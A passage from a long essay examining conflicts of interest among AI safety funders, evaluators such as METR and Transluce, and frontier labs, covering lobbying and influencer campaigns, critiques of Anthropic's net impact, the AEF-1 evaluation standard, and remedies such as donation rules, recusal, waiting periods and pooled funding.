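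Johnston's method can show which accounts were vocal, but not whether anyone coordinated them. He chose accounts because they were making these attacks, and he didn't report a similar analysis of accounts that defended AI safety, which may also have posted in bursts and had backers with a stake in the dispute. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by then, so a sudden reaction didn't require an organizer. Johnston also has a side in this dispute, since he runs the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind Model Republic. But he is no ally of Anthropic, and he later signed the MisAnthropic Statement.

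Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) later found better evidence of payment. It followed shortened links in influencers' posts through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company. It identified more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to promote mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers." Only one post labeled as an advertisement mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The rest of the evidence is circumstantial, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Some of the campaigns also attacked OpenAI. Brockman is unlikely to have wanted to pay for those, so there were probably several clients.

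*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the Leading the Future super PAC network, and that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Gage's summary of the network's beliefs includes the claim that regulation entrenches incumbents. This is a natural position for venture capitalists who invest in start-ups, but a strange one for Brockman, because OpenAI is one of the largest incumbents and should welcome such regulation if the claim is true.

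David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, has repeatedly argued that the labs' calls for a slowdown are attempted regulatory capture. Innovation Council Action, a group that opposes AI regulation, has made the same argument. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reports that two of the group's three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, which Sacks founded. Craft said it was not a donor and that employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Hashim writes for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, but anyone can check the directors' names in the company filing.

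None of this refutes Bass or Wang, since a venture capitalist with a financial stake can still be right about someone else's. But people who dismiss METR because of its distant connections to Anthropic should be at least as wary of an accusation promoted by people with direct investments in AI.

### Too quiet or too loud

Critics inside the safety community, such as Holly Elmore, say that ties to the labs make safety groups too quiet, while Bass and his allies say the ties make them too loud. The table shows what each charge predicts about groups and people with lab ties.

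| Subject | Too quiet | Too loud | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | They avoid asking for one | They want a slowdown that preserves Anthropic's lead | METR has backed only conditional pauses, while Dario Amodei called for industry-wide limits when Anthropic was ahead |
| Regulation | They settle for rules the labs can live with | They want expensive rules that only large labs can afford | Anthropic's political money has mostly backed transparency, federal safeguards and export controls |
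| A particular lab | They go easy on Anthropic | They go easy on Anthropic and attack its rivals | METR has criticized Anthropic's reports but avoided comparing labs on safety |

Both charges predict gentle treatment of Anthropic, so examples of it can't show which one is right. The funding of pause campaigns is more informative. By Elmore's account, the field's largest funder turned down PauseAI US, one of the loudest groups. If Anthropic's wealth were being used to spread alarm, PauseAI US should have been an attractive group to fund. The rejection fits the "too quiet" charge better, although the funder may have had other reasons. Jaan Tallinn's support for PauseAI US fits neither charge, because a halt would probably reduce the value of his Anthropic shares.

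Anthropic's record on regulation also fits the "too loud" charge poorly. The company lobbied to soften California's 2024 safety bill, and its own draft federal bill would have overridden much state law. A company that wanted to burden its competitors with regulation would have done the opposite. The charge is more plausible for Amodei's 2026 proposal to place outside evaluators in every frontier company, because a large lab could afford that much more easily than a small one. Even then, the effect on competitors would depend heavily on which companies counted as frontier labs and who paid for the evaluators.

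The timing also weakens Bass's argument. If Anthropic's rising value were driving public fear, that fear should have grown fairly steadily over the sixteen months in which he says the stake multiplied. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research that suggests AI's importance to the public rose more in one week after Coxon's resignation than in the whole previous year. Events explain that jump better than Anthropic's rising value does. MIRI was also warning about superintelligence long before Anthropic existed.

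The two charges are compatible if people with ties speak out about AI in general but say little about Anthropic. That would benefit Anthropic, since frightened legislators would turn to the lab they thought was safest. The 2023 extinction statement, which several lab leaders signed, came closest to this pattern. The MisAnthropic Statement did the opposite, though nobody from METR was among the signatories displayed.

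### Whether the attacks have worked

Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that the accusation appears in a memo they obtained, which was circulating in the White House that September. A Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote the memo, which claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and describes the family tie between the Amodeis and Holden Karnofsky as part of "The Anthropic knot." It also credits Dario Amodei with helping to build the movement. He was an early supporter, but two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, are usually credited with founding it.

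Officials repeated the theme in public. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Pentagon post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism," and reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous." But the administration already opposed most AI regulation, so the attacks may have given officials a new argument without changing anyone's mind.

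The administration also kept working on the risks, so officials can apparently reject the people giving a warning and still act on part of it. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the administration's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October and commissioned a report on AI risks, including loss of control. It asked Michael himself to set up a system for reporting AI incidents, which safety advocates had long supported.

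Some journalists took up the charge. Three days after Bass's post, the *Washington Examiner* published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). In the *New York Post*, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported that some lawmakers saw the company's safety campaign as a disguised attempt to shut out competitors. But conservative outlets had run similar stories before Coxon resigned. In July, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) accused opponents of AI of concealing who was behind them.

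The public seems less persuaded. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI appeared to grow after officials began their campaign. Gage writes that in the November midterms, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. But someone can vote against a data centre because of its electricity use without having heard of METR. Fear of AI might also have grown faster without the attacks.

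These figures don't show whether the attacks have damaged trust in particular safety groups, but a simple experiment could help. Researchers could show one of METR's findings to a random half of a sample, show the other half the same finding with an accurate account of METR's funding and friendships, and ask both halves how much they believe it. They should report the results separately for Republicans and Democrats, because an evaluator that only one party trusts would be much less useful to Congress.

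Cutting every tie to Anthropic would not end the accusations. In an online discussion among effective altruists, Levine argued that the opposition was "always latently there" because companies have commercial reasons to resist rules. OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 supports this. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025) reported that OpenAI sent legal demands for documents to safety nonprofits after several of them opposed its restructuring. OpenAI said it found the opposition suspicious because it followed a lawsuit by Elon Musk, so the supposed hidden backer had nothing to do with Anthropic.

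Opponents would therefore probably have found someone else to put at the centre of their diagrams. But the shares, marriages and friendships around Anthropic are real, and readers who confirm them may be more willing to believe the false claims made alongside them. The problem could grow as Anthropic's staff begin to give away their shares. In *The Flood*, Leicht warned that newly rich lab employees might give large sums to the few safety groups already active in Washington and provoke a "forceful backlash."

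## How the ties bias the community's account of its own support for labs

Members of the safety community still argue about whether they were right to fund OpenAI, invest in Anthropic and send researchers to both. The people who know most about these decisions are usually the ones who made the grants, bought the shares or took the jobs, so they have reason to hope they did more good than harm.

People with ties to a lab can honestly misjudge whether supporting it did net good. Anyone judging this has to decide which effects to list, how likely each one is, what would have happened otherwise, and whom to ask. None of these decisions has an obviously right answer, and a slight bias in each can make a harmful record look good.

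### Discounting one column

Suppose that support for a lab led to benefits worth 60 and harms worth 80, and that half of each would have happened anyway. The support then made a difference of 30 in benefits and 40 in harms, for a net effect of −10. From the same history, someone who halves only the harms gets 60 minus 40, or +20, and someone who halves only the benefits gets 30 minus 80, or −50.

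Discounting the harms and benefits by the same percentage can never turn a negative total positive. So anyone who relies on replaceability to defend a harmful-looking record must believe that a larger share of the harms than of the benefits would have happened anyway. In this example, if half of the harms would have happened anyway, the total is positive only if less than a third of the benefits would have.

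That belief is often reasonable. Stronger models make money, so if one company won't build them, another probably will, whereas few companies make money by showing the public that their own model deceives people. But some safety work is good for business. Customers don't want a chatbot that insults them, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would train its chatbot to be polite. Each benefit and harm therefore needs its own estimate of how likely another company would be to produce it.

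Comparing a lab with its rivals raises a similar problem. One person who thinks all the labs do harm guessed that if an average lab does 100 units of damage per dollar it spends, Anthropic does 75. If each dollar Anthropic spends replaces a dollar that another lab would have spent, it prevents 25 units of damage. If it adds to other labs' spending, it causes 75. On these numbers, Anthropic reduces total damage only if each dollar it spends displaces more than 75 cents of other labs' spending. The same person thought Anthropic mostly added to the competition. Supporters who say Anthropic is safer than its rivals may be right, but they also need to show that its spending replaces enough of theirs.

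### The funders' accounts

Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it would later review whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk. Magnuson (2022), in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, reported that he had looked for the review and found nothing. He guessed that Open Philanthropy had reached an unfavourable verdict, since it had made no further grants to OpenAI. But as a reader pointed out, OpenAI had created a for-profit arm in 2019 and needed charity much less, so the lack of another grant is weak evidence for his guess.

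Holden Karnofsky defended the grant to Patel by comparing OpenAI with the company that might have taken its place. He was consistent, because he asked what the substitute would have done about safety as well as speed. But his comparison assumes that a similar company would have appeared at about the same time, which many of OpenAI's critics deny.

An online argument about the grant shows how easily a defender can leave out a major harm. One defender wrote that the main downside was that the grant might have served as an endorsement and drawn effective altruists to work at OpenAI. A reader objected that this left out the possibility that the grant had sped up AI. The defender then estimated that effective altruists working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though the grant was not responsible for most of them being there. The defender still thought their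 presence was probably good on balance, which may be right, but the effect left out of the original list was large by the defender's own estimate.

Another participant thought the grant had already proved worthwhile, because OpenAI had announced in 2023 that it would spend 20 percent of its computing power on alignment over four years. A reader replied that this would be a tiny share of what OpenAI had by the end of that period, since the computing used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1 percent of the 2027 amount. The grant's defender had also treated OpenAI's promise as already kept.

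Jaan Tallinn has been harder on himself. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said he had invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care" and to steer them toward safety. By 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed," an unusually plain admission from a funder that an expected benefit never arrived.

Tallinn defends his investment in Anthropic by arguing that venture capitalists would have supplied the money if he hadn't. A critic replied that his endorsement was much harder to replace than his money. The critic thought most of Anthropic's early staff joined because safety people seemed to approve of the company, and that an investor could hardly have told them it was bad for the world. Tallinn could be right about the money and still have underestimated the harm, because a venture capitalist's approval would have meant little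 to a researcher worried about extinction.

### Carlsmith's estimate for Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, published one of the more careful assessments of Anthropic by someone with a stake in it. He thought the company was probably good for the world because a frontier lab can do some valuable things that outsiders can't easily do, and he expected Anthropic to do more of them than most labs would. He judged that these benefits outweighed the harm from Anthropic's "marginal role" in speeding up AI, intensifying the race and releasing risky models.

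His wording resembles the calculation that gave +20. He calls the harms marginal, so he has already subtracted what other companies would have done. He describes the benefits as things that labs are uniquely placed to do, which suggests that little of their value would exist otherwise. But he also says that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them, which compares it with other labs. He may have discounted both the harms and the benefits, but he gives no numbers, so readers can't tell by how much.

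Several of his footnotes correct for the bias. In one, he warns that anyone imagining a world without Anthropic should also consider what its staff would be doing instead. Some would presumably be doing safety research at a university, a government institute or another lab, so part of Anthropic's good work is replaceable. In another, he says that concentrating so much of the field's talent at Anthropic may do harm that the comparison misses. He also concedes that Anthropic's researchers have accelerated AI in the past.

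These are the right corrections, but a reader who skips the footnotes would miss most of them, and he doesn't say how much they changed his estimate. Many of the benefits he lists are also in the future, such as calling for a pause at the right time or switching to a huge amount of automated safety research. If 40 of the 60 units of benefit depend on future actions, and Anthropic has an even chance of taking them, the expected benefit falls to 40. If half the benefits and half the harms would have happened anyway, the net effect is 20 minus 40, or −20.

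Carlsmith thought a safety researcher could do good even at a company that does net harm, so he could have taken the job whatever he concluded about the company's overall effect. That meant he needed a favourable conclusion less than most people in his position.

### Influence on rivals

Six months after joining Anthropic, Karnofsky also made a case for working at a frontier company in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks such a company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that other companies might adopt, trying out policies that regulators could later require, and gathering data on what advanced AI can do.

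He rejected the idea that the companies all want to go slowly and rush only to beat one another. If he is right, Anthropic's rivals would be moving fast even without it, and it contributes little to the race. So he expects other companies to copy Anthropic's safety measures but not to speed up because of its products. Both could be true, since a safeguard that takes few resources is easy to copy and a company already going as fast as it can is unable to speed up. But these beliefs are very convenient for someone at Anthropic, and each needs its own evidence.

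Interviewers often have ties too. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Karnofsky in 2023, it disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Listeners could take both facts into account, but they were still hearing a group interview its own funder.

Informal polling has the same weakness. An Anthropic employee wrote that most people he talked to, including MIRI employees, thought the world would be worse off without the company. Someone from MIRI asked him to change this to "some" MIRI employees. He could not have learned much even from an exact count, because people who think Anthropic should never have existed are probably less likely to discuss this with its staff.

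### Ellen's case against Anthropic's founders

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field, argued the opposite in a 2025 post. Ellen wrote that Anthropic's early researchers had "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists," first at OpenAI and then at their own company. Dario Amodei had co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most of Anthropic's seven founders had also worked on a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data, computing power and parameters. Ellen thought publishing it had encouraged competitors to scale up faster.

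Amodei's circle expected someone else to do this soon if they didn't. Ellen disputed that, drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Google's leaders had refused to invest much more in language models until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got a billion dollars for such a project without first explaining its use. Ellen guessed that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

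This is better evidence about replaceability than most defenders of the labs have offered, but it mainly shows what Google and Chinese investors were doing. It doesn't rule out that another start-up would have tried the same thing a year later, and Hao also reports that OpenAI's other leaders were keen to scale up.

Ellen discounted the benefits for replaceability but not the harms, which gave −50. The founders had helped develop ways of training models on human feedback, which made the models safer in some respects. Ellen argued that any company that got there first would have done much of this anyway, because customers and governments would have insisted. Ellen gave reasons for each choice, so the difference doesn't prove bias, but a critic of the labs can slip into discounting only the benefits as easily as an investor can slip into discounting only the harms.

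Ellen warned that the post was not a balanced analysis and said it felt unfair to leave out other good things Anthropic's staff had done. The post also skips the details of their safety research, partly because Ellen doubts that anyone can control an AI more capable than people well enough to keep it safe. If that's true, Anthropic's safety research is worth very little and replaceability hardly matters. A reader who thinks such control is possible has more reason to accept the post's history than its conclusion.

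Sometimes the two sides disagree about whether the same event was a benefit or a harm. In OpenAI's early years, a common argument there was that slow progress would let powerful chips pile up unused, so that AI would later improve in a sudden and more dangerous jump. A former OpenAI researcher guessed that scaling up early had done more good, by avoiding this jump, than all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. Ellen replied that using more chips leads manufacturers to build more, and that even the most reckless company could use the same excuse. Those objections alone aren't enough to dismiss the argument, but it appealed to people who were already scaling up.

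One reader thought critics also overlook how the labs change when cautious people stay away. If everyone who fears a catastrophe refuses to work on making AI more capable, the people who remain will be less worried about one. The reader thought this effect was bigger than the resulting slowdown. Having safety-minded people at the labs is therefore a real benefit, if they keep their views and have some say in what the company does.

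### Samin's critique

Mikhail Samin, who runs two small AI governance nonprofits, published a long critique of Anthropic in November 2025, mainly to argue that people should not trust its leaders. Whether they are honest is a separate question from whether the company does net good. One former MIRI researcher, for example, thought Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or very bad at predicting their own behaviour when they suggested they wouldn't push the frontier of AI, but he also thought it was probably good that they had pushed it.

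Samin concluded that if the danger is as great as he believes, Anthropic does enormous net harm by speeding up AI. He acknowledged that the other frontier companies were worse, but he didn't estimate what would have happened without Anthropic. He endorsed a complaint by three other people that Anthropic had never published an estimate of the risk it creates and the risk it removes. It is fair to ask for that estimate from a company that puts everyone else at risk, and more reasonable than asking for it from a critic with much less information.

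His treatment of motives is less even-handed. He said that Anthropic had behaved better than its rivals over California's 2024 safety bill, but he attributed this entirely to its need to look good to its own staff. He took its bad behaviour as evidence of what its leaders really wanted. By that standard, nothing good Anthropic did could count in its favour. Motives also matter less when the question is whether the company did net good, because a letter that helps a bill pass is useful whatever the reason for sending it.

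Samin made a stronger point about how Anthropic handles uncertainty. In March 2023 the company wrote that it should always act as though AI might be extremely hard to make safe, unless it had enough evidence otherwise. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that there would be no way to control the technology. Between the two statements, the burden of proof moved from showing that AI is safe to showing that it is dangerous. A company could make that change without learning anything new about AI, and its estimate of the harm it causes would still fall.

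People's estimates of the risk of catastrophe explain less of the disagreement about Anthropic than they seem to, though a reader suggested that they explain most of it. If the risk is half as great as Samin thinks, speeding up AI does half as much harm, but research that reduces the risk is also worth half as much. A lower estimate makes the labs look better mainly because their ordinary benefits, such as new medicines, count for more by comparison.

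### What the critics have at stake

Critics of the labs have interests too. Samin's nonprofits depend on donors and volunteers who might otherwise support people at Anthropic. Ellen argued publicly against responsible scaling policies in 2023, so her judgement would be confirmed if Anthropic turned out to have done harm. Neither stands to gain anything close to the value of a founder's shares. But someone who has spent years warning that a company will betray its supporters would find it painful to be wrong, and might lose followers by admitting it.

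People who stayed out of the labs can also want a particular answer. One commenter on Ellen's post recalled being on the edge of the same social circle, and felt relieved not to have joined the people who went on to build AI and get rich. A finding that Anthropic had done great good would give someone in that position a reason to regret staying out.

Financial interests don't always predict which side people take. One of the sharpest critics of Samin's post disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, so he had some reason to welcome an attack on Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. But he complained that Samin was trying to lower trust in Anthropic rather than understand it, and had not considered whether its leaders had changed their minds.

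### When a motive is evidence

Pointing out that someone has a motive doesn't refute their argument. Whether Google's leaders hesitated over language models before ChatGPT doesn't depend on who brings it up. A stake may also result from a belief rather than cause it. People who think Anthropic does good are more likely to work there and buy its shares, so its employees would think better of it than outsiders do even if nobody's judgement were biased. Nearly everyone who knows the labs well has some tie to them, so ignoring people with ties would leave the question mostly to people who don't know the labs well.

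Guesses about motives are also hard to test. One reader said Carlsmith was straining to justify a job he knew deep down was wrong. Another replied that he probably just weighed the arguments differently, and neither reader could prove their claim. In the comments on Samin's post, the OpenAI shareholder wondered whether being Russian had made Samin quick to assume bad faith in the powerful. Samin objected, and several comments later the discussion was no closer to settling whether Anthropic had kept its promises.

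Readers should weigh a person's motives when they have to take that person's word for something. They can look up who wrote the scaling laws paper, so Ellen's opinion of Anthropic is no reason to doubt her claim about that. But an Anthropic employee who disagreed with Ellen said his view rested partly on information he couldn't share. That information may well change a fair reader's mind, but outsiders can't examine it, so his job should lower their confidence in his conclusion, just as anonymous sources should lower their confidence in a critic's.

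Ties to labs can also bias estimates of what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so these estimates are guesses even when an author sets out every step. Experiments on self-serving bias suggest that even sincere people lean toward their own side when the facts are unclear, as they are here. An author who says only true things can also mislead by leaving others out, and readers can't detect this by checking what was written.

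Samin proposed a way to detect bias from a series of decisions. He argued that if Anthropic's leaders were only learning from experience, they should sometimes have become more cautious, but that they kept changing their minds in the direction that suited the company. If six changes of mind were independent and equally likely to go either way, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that all six favoured the company.

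However, the changes were probably not independent. A single new belief, such as that rivals would never slow down, could explain all of them. Samin also chose the examples himself, and a critic is likely to miss changes in the other direction. His method would be more convincing with a complete list of the company's policy changes, drawn up by someone who didn't know what it was for.

A conflict of interest should lower confidence in a verdict most when the verdict is close. Suppose an investor estimates that half of the 80 units of harm would have happened anyway, but only 20 percent of the 60 units of benefit. The net effect is 48 minus 40, or +8. If the true figure for the benefits is 35 percent, the net effect is 39 minus 40, or −1. Estimates of what would have happened anyway can easily be off by 15 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the verdict here. If the benefits had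 been worth 200 units, the same error would only have reduced the net effect from +120 to +90. Carlsmith described his own verdict on Anthropic as uncertain, so readers who know that he was about to work there and own its shares have good reason to be less sure than he was.

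## Remedies and what each would fix

Donations from a lab or its staff are the easiest tie for a safety group to cut, because the group can see them and refuse them. It's harder to write rules about friendships with lab staff, hopes of working at a lab, and donors' investments in labs. A group can refuse every donation from labs and their staff and still have these other ties.

### Refusing the labs' money

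METR doesn't take payment from labs, and it has become stricter about gifts from their employees. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from lab employees who weren't senior decision-makers, provided such gifts made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026, METR had told Transformer that it refused money from company executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions. METR's *Why donate?* now excludes any gift "made by or at the direction of" frontier lab employees. This wording also covers gifts made through donor-advised funds, which many Anthropic employees will use, even though the fund is legally the donor.

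This strictness can leave a group with less money to hire staff. Barnes explained that METR needs people who might otherwise work at the labs, and that fundraising limited how many it could hire. METR can probably afford the rule now, after raising $71 million in six months, but less famous groups may not be able to. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees supplied 32 percent of the evaluator's revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees another 6 percent. Under METR's rule, Transluce would have lost more than a third of its income that year.

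Transluce accepts funding linked to AI labs and publishes the percentages every year. With each evaluation, it also discloses whether it has had funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees. But it counts donors as employees only if they worked at a lab when they gave. If an Anthropic researcher resigned in June and donated $10 million of Anthropic stock in July, the donation would not be included in the percentage from lab employees.

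The table compares the published rules. Most of the information on donations comes from Transformer, and Coefficient Giving's row comes from Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, which predates the funder's name change.

| Organization | Published rule | What the rule doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses gifts from labs and their employees | Free tokens, donors who own lab shares |
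| Tarbell Center | Refuses gifts from frontier AI companies and, for now, their employees | Foundations that own lab shares |
| Transluce | May accept both, with disclosure | Gifts from people who have left a lab |
| Epoch AI | Accepts money from labs | Dependence on the labs themselves |
| Coefficient Giving | Staff report relationships and investments, and some must step aside | Lab shares owned by its donors |
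| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, MIRI | None on gifts from lab employees, as of March 2026 | Any such gifts |

A donation rule can miss large indirect ties. The Tarbell Center, which supports AI journalism, would refuse $100 from an OpenAI engineer. Yet it publishes Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient Giving's main donor may hold billions in Anthropic stock. A direct gift is the closer tie, but a large indirect one could easily matter more.

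Donations from Anthropic's staff could also disqualify groups from reviewing the company. Its 2026 safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of that policy, has pointed out that the company's employees could become "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best suited to do the reviewing.

### Disclosure and stepping aside

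Coefficient's policy, unlike most of the others, covers close friends. Each grant investigator lists the relationships and interests that could sway them, including relatives, romantic partners, past employers and mentors, and updates the list at least once a year. The organization's lawyers pick out the serious conflicts and decide how the investigator must handle them. Sometimes the investigator only has to disclose the conflict to the people approving the grant. In other cases, an independent reviewer has to assess the grant, or the investigator must withdraw completely.

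That decision depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. Coefficient's technical safety team had only three grant investigators in late 2025, so one recusal would have removed a third of them. Recusal is most needed in small teams whose members all know the same people, but it's also hardest to arrange there.

Outsiders don't see the lists, and they have rarely seen the relationships since the disclosure policy changed in 2017. The policy also defines a conflict as one between an individual's private interests and their job, so it would require an investigator to report $10,000 of Anthropic stock if it might affect their grants, but wouldn't require anyone to report that the grant budget itself might depend on Anthropic's share price.

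Journalists use recusal too. Under Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company directly but may still write about the industry. This rule is sensible for most stories but works less well for one about a pause in AI development, which could affect the value of the spouse's shares more than most stories about the company would.

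Disclosure is easier than recusal, but it reduces privacy and leaves the tie in place. Experiments suggest that people don't know how far to discount what a conflicted adviser tells them, so vague disclosures probably help least. Readers can compare Transluce's 32 percent with last year's figure or another group's. METR's disclosure that "some" staff have strong social ties to lab employees is much harder to use. METR could improve it without naming anyone by stating how many of the people who wrote a given report have close friends at the company.

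METR's reasonable-person test is good, but the METR staff who apply it have to imagine how an outsider would react to their conflicts of interest. They could occasionally show the details to a few dozen outsiders and ask how they react.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set a common standard for access, transparency and independence with its *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1), published in December 2025. The evaluators largely wrote the rules for themselves. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report*.

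AEF-1 requires that the company being evaluated not control the evaluator organizationally or financially. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy, follow it, and clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation. A checklist turns these requirements into specific questions. The AI Evaluator Forum lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters.

After Joe Bak-Coleman's first essay on evaluators' independence, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, and he wrote a second essay about its loopholes. He complained that the standard runs to 19 pages without drawing on the large literature on conflicts of interest, while the medical journal editors' policy takes about a page. The comparison of lengths is a bit unfair, because the medical policy doesn't have to cover access to secret AI models, but ignoring what medicine has learned is harder to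 excuse.

His clearest example concerns jobs. The checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals normally ask about the recent past as well, and *PNAS*, a leading journal, asks about the previous 48 months.

Two cases Bak-Coleman found show that an evaluator can complete the checklist honestly and still leave out something most readers would want to know. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its report about four companies, including OpenAI, but his old job doesn't appear in that report's checklist. Neither case shows that anyone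 softened a finding.

The standard also doesn't expressly bar an evaluator under Anthropic's financial control from assessing a rival such as OpenAI, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares Anthropic held in it. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. There's no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but OpenAI's customers might still want to know that its main competitor had invested in one of its assessors.

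AEF-1 addresses shares held directly by an evaluator's spouse or dependants, but its checklist has no specific question that would reveal a sister's shares. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about ties to friends and colleagues, that evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it can't stop a lab from using future access as leverage. No disclosure form could remove that leverage, because every evaluator that hopes to be invited back would have to give the same answer.

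AEF-1's general requirement to disclose potential conflicts applies even where the checklist has no matching question, and its requirement to publish a conflict policy leaves room for stricter rules like METR's. Bak-Coleman learned about the job talks from METR's own disclosures, but METR is unusually candid. A checklist is meant to get the same information from people who are less forthcoming, and a few more questions would take five minutes to answer.

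### Waiting periods

A waiting period would stop people from evaluating a lab too soon after working there, or from taking a job there too soon after evaluating it. It would do more than disclosure to prevent the conflict facing Bak-Coleman's Raggedy Andy, an imaginary evaluator who hopes for a job at the company he is assessing. AEF-1's employment question does not require a waiting period.

The right length for a cooling-off period is hard to choose. If METR turned *PNAS*'s 48-month disclosure window into a ban, nobody who had worked at Anthropic since late 2022 could assess the company now. That would exclude everyone who had worked on its recent models, so METR would lose people who know where problems are likely to be. A ban of six months or a year would exclude fewer people, but when it ended, former employees might still have friends at the company or own its shares.

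A ban on later jobs would probably be worse for recruitment. METR already competes with labs that pay far more, and it would have to ask new staff to give up those salaries for a period after leaving too. It might not be able to enforce the ban, since California generally voids contracts that stop people from taking another job. A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems by requiring anyone who starts talking to a lab about a job to tell their manager that day and stop working on assessments of that lab.

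### Selling the shares

Selling lab shares removes the owner's direct financial interest in the lab's success. Evaluators give up little by doing this, and some already avoid holding shares. Transluce does not hold shares in AI developers or other assets directly tied to their value, and Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no Anthropic shares. A charity with Transluce's rule has to sell donated lab stock promptly and may have trouble accepting shares that it can't yet sell.

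For large donors, selling their shares could mean giving up billions in future grants. If they give the shares to a nonprofit, as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna did, the charitable money still depends on the company's value. A blind trust, whose manager trades without telling the owner what it holds, wouldn't help much at first, because the owner knows the trust holds the company's stock until the manager sells it.

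Labs could also pay their safety staff in cash rather than shares, without changing their total pay. Researchers who recommended a delay would then risk less of their own money. But if a lab used the change to cut their pay, people who were only somewhat worried about safety might move to better-paid work on making models more capable.

### Who should pay evaluators

Several proposals would let labs pay for evaluation without each choosing and paying its own evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. If five companies contributed equally, one angry company could withdraw only a fifth of the money. The fund would give less protection to an evaluator whose findings were bad for every lab, for example that none could safely train its next model, because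 all five contributors would then have a reason to cut the budget. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* adds that no evaluator should depend critically on one funder or have company representatives on its board.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies and decide which auditor examines which company. Neutral assignment would stop a lab from quietly replacing an evaluator whose reports it disliked, which a pooled fund alone would not do. But the fees would be opt-in, so a careful company might join to reassure its customers while a reckless one, which the public most needs audited, stayed out.

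A compulsory levy would close that gap. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a 0.5 percent levy on revenue would raise about $163 million a year from Anthropic alone, more than twice what METR raised in its record half-year. Anthropic expects to spend at least $200 million a year on Accenture's evaluation, so it could afford the levy, and the main difficulty would be passing the law.

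Governments can also pay evaluators directly. METR says it already receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Public money reduces dependence on lab shares but creates dependence on politicians, some of whom have attacked effective altruists this autumn. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for US agencies to act independently. The federation's own clearinghouse could face the same pressure. Funding from several governments would be safer than funding from one, since they are unlikely to turn hostile at the same time.

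### More grantmakers

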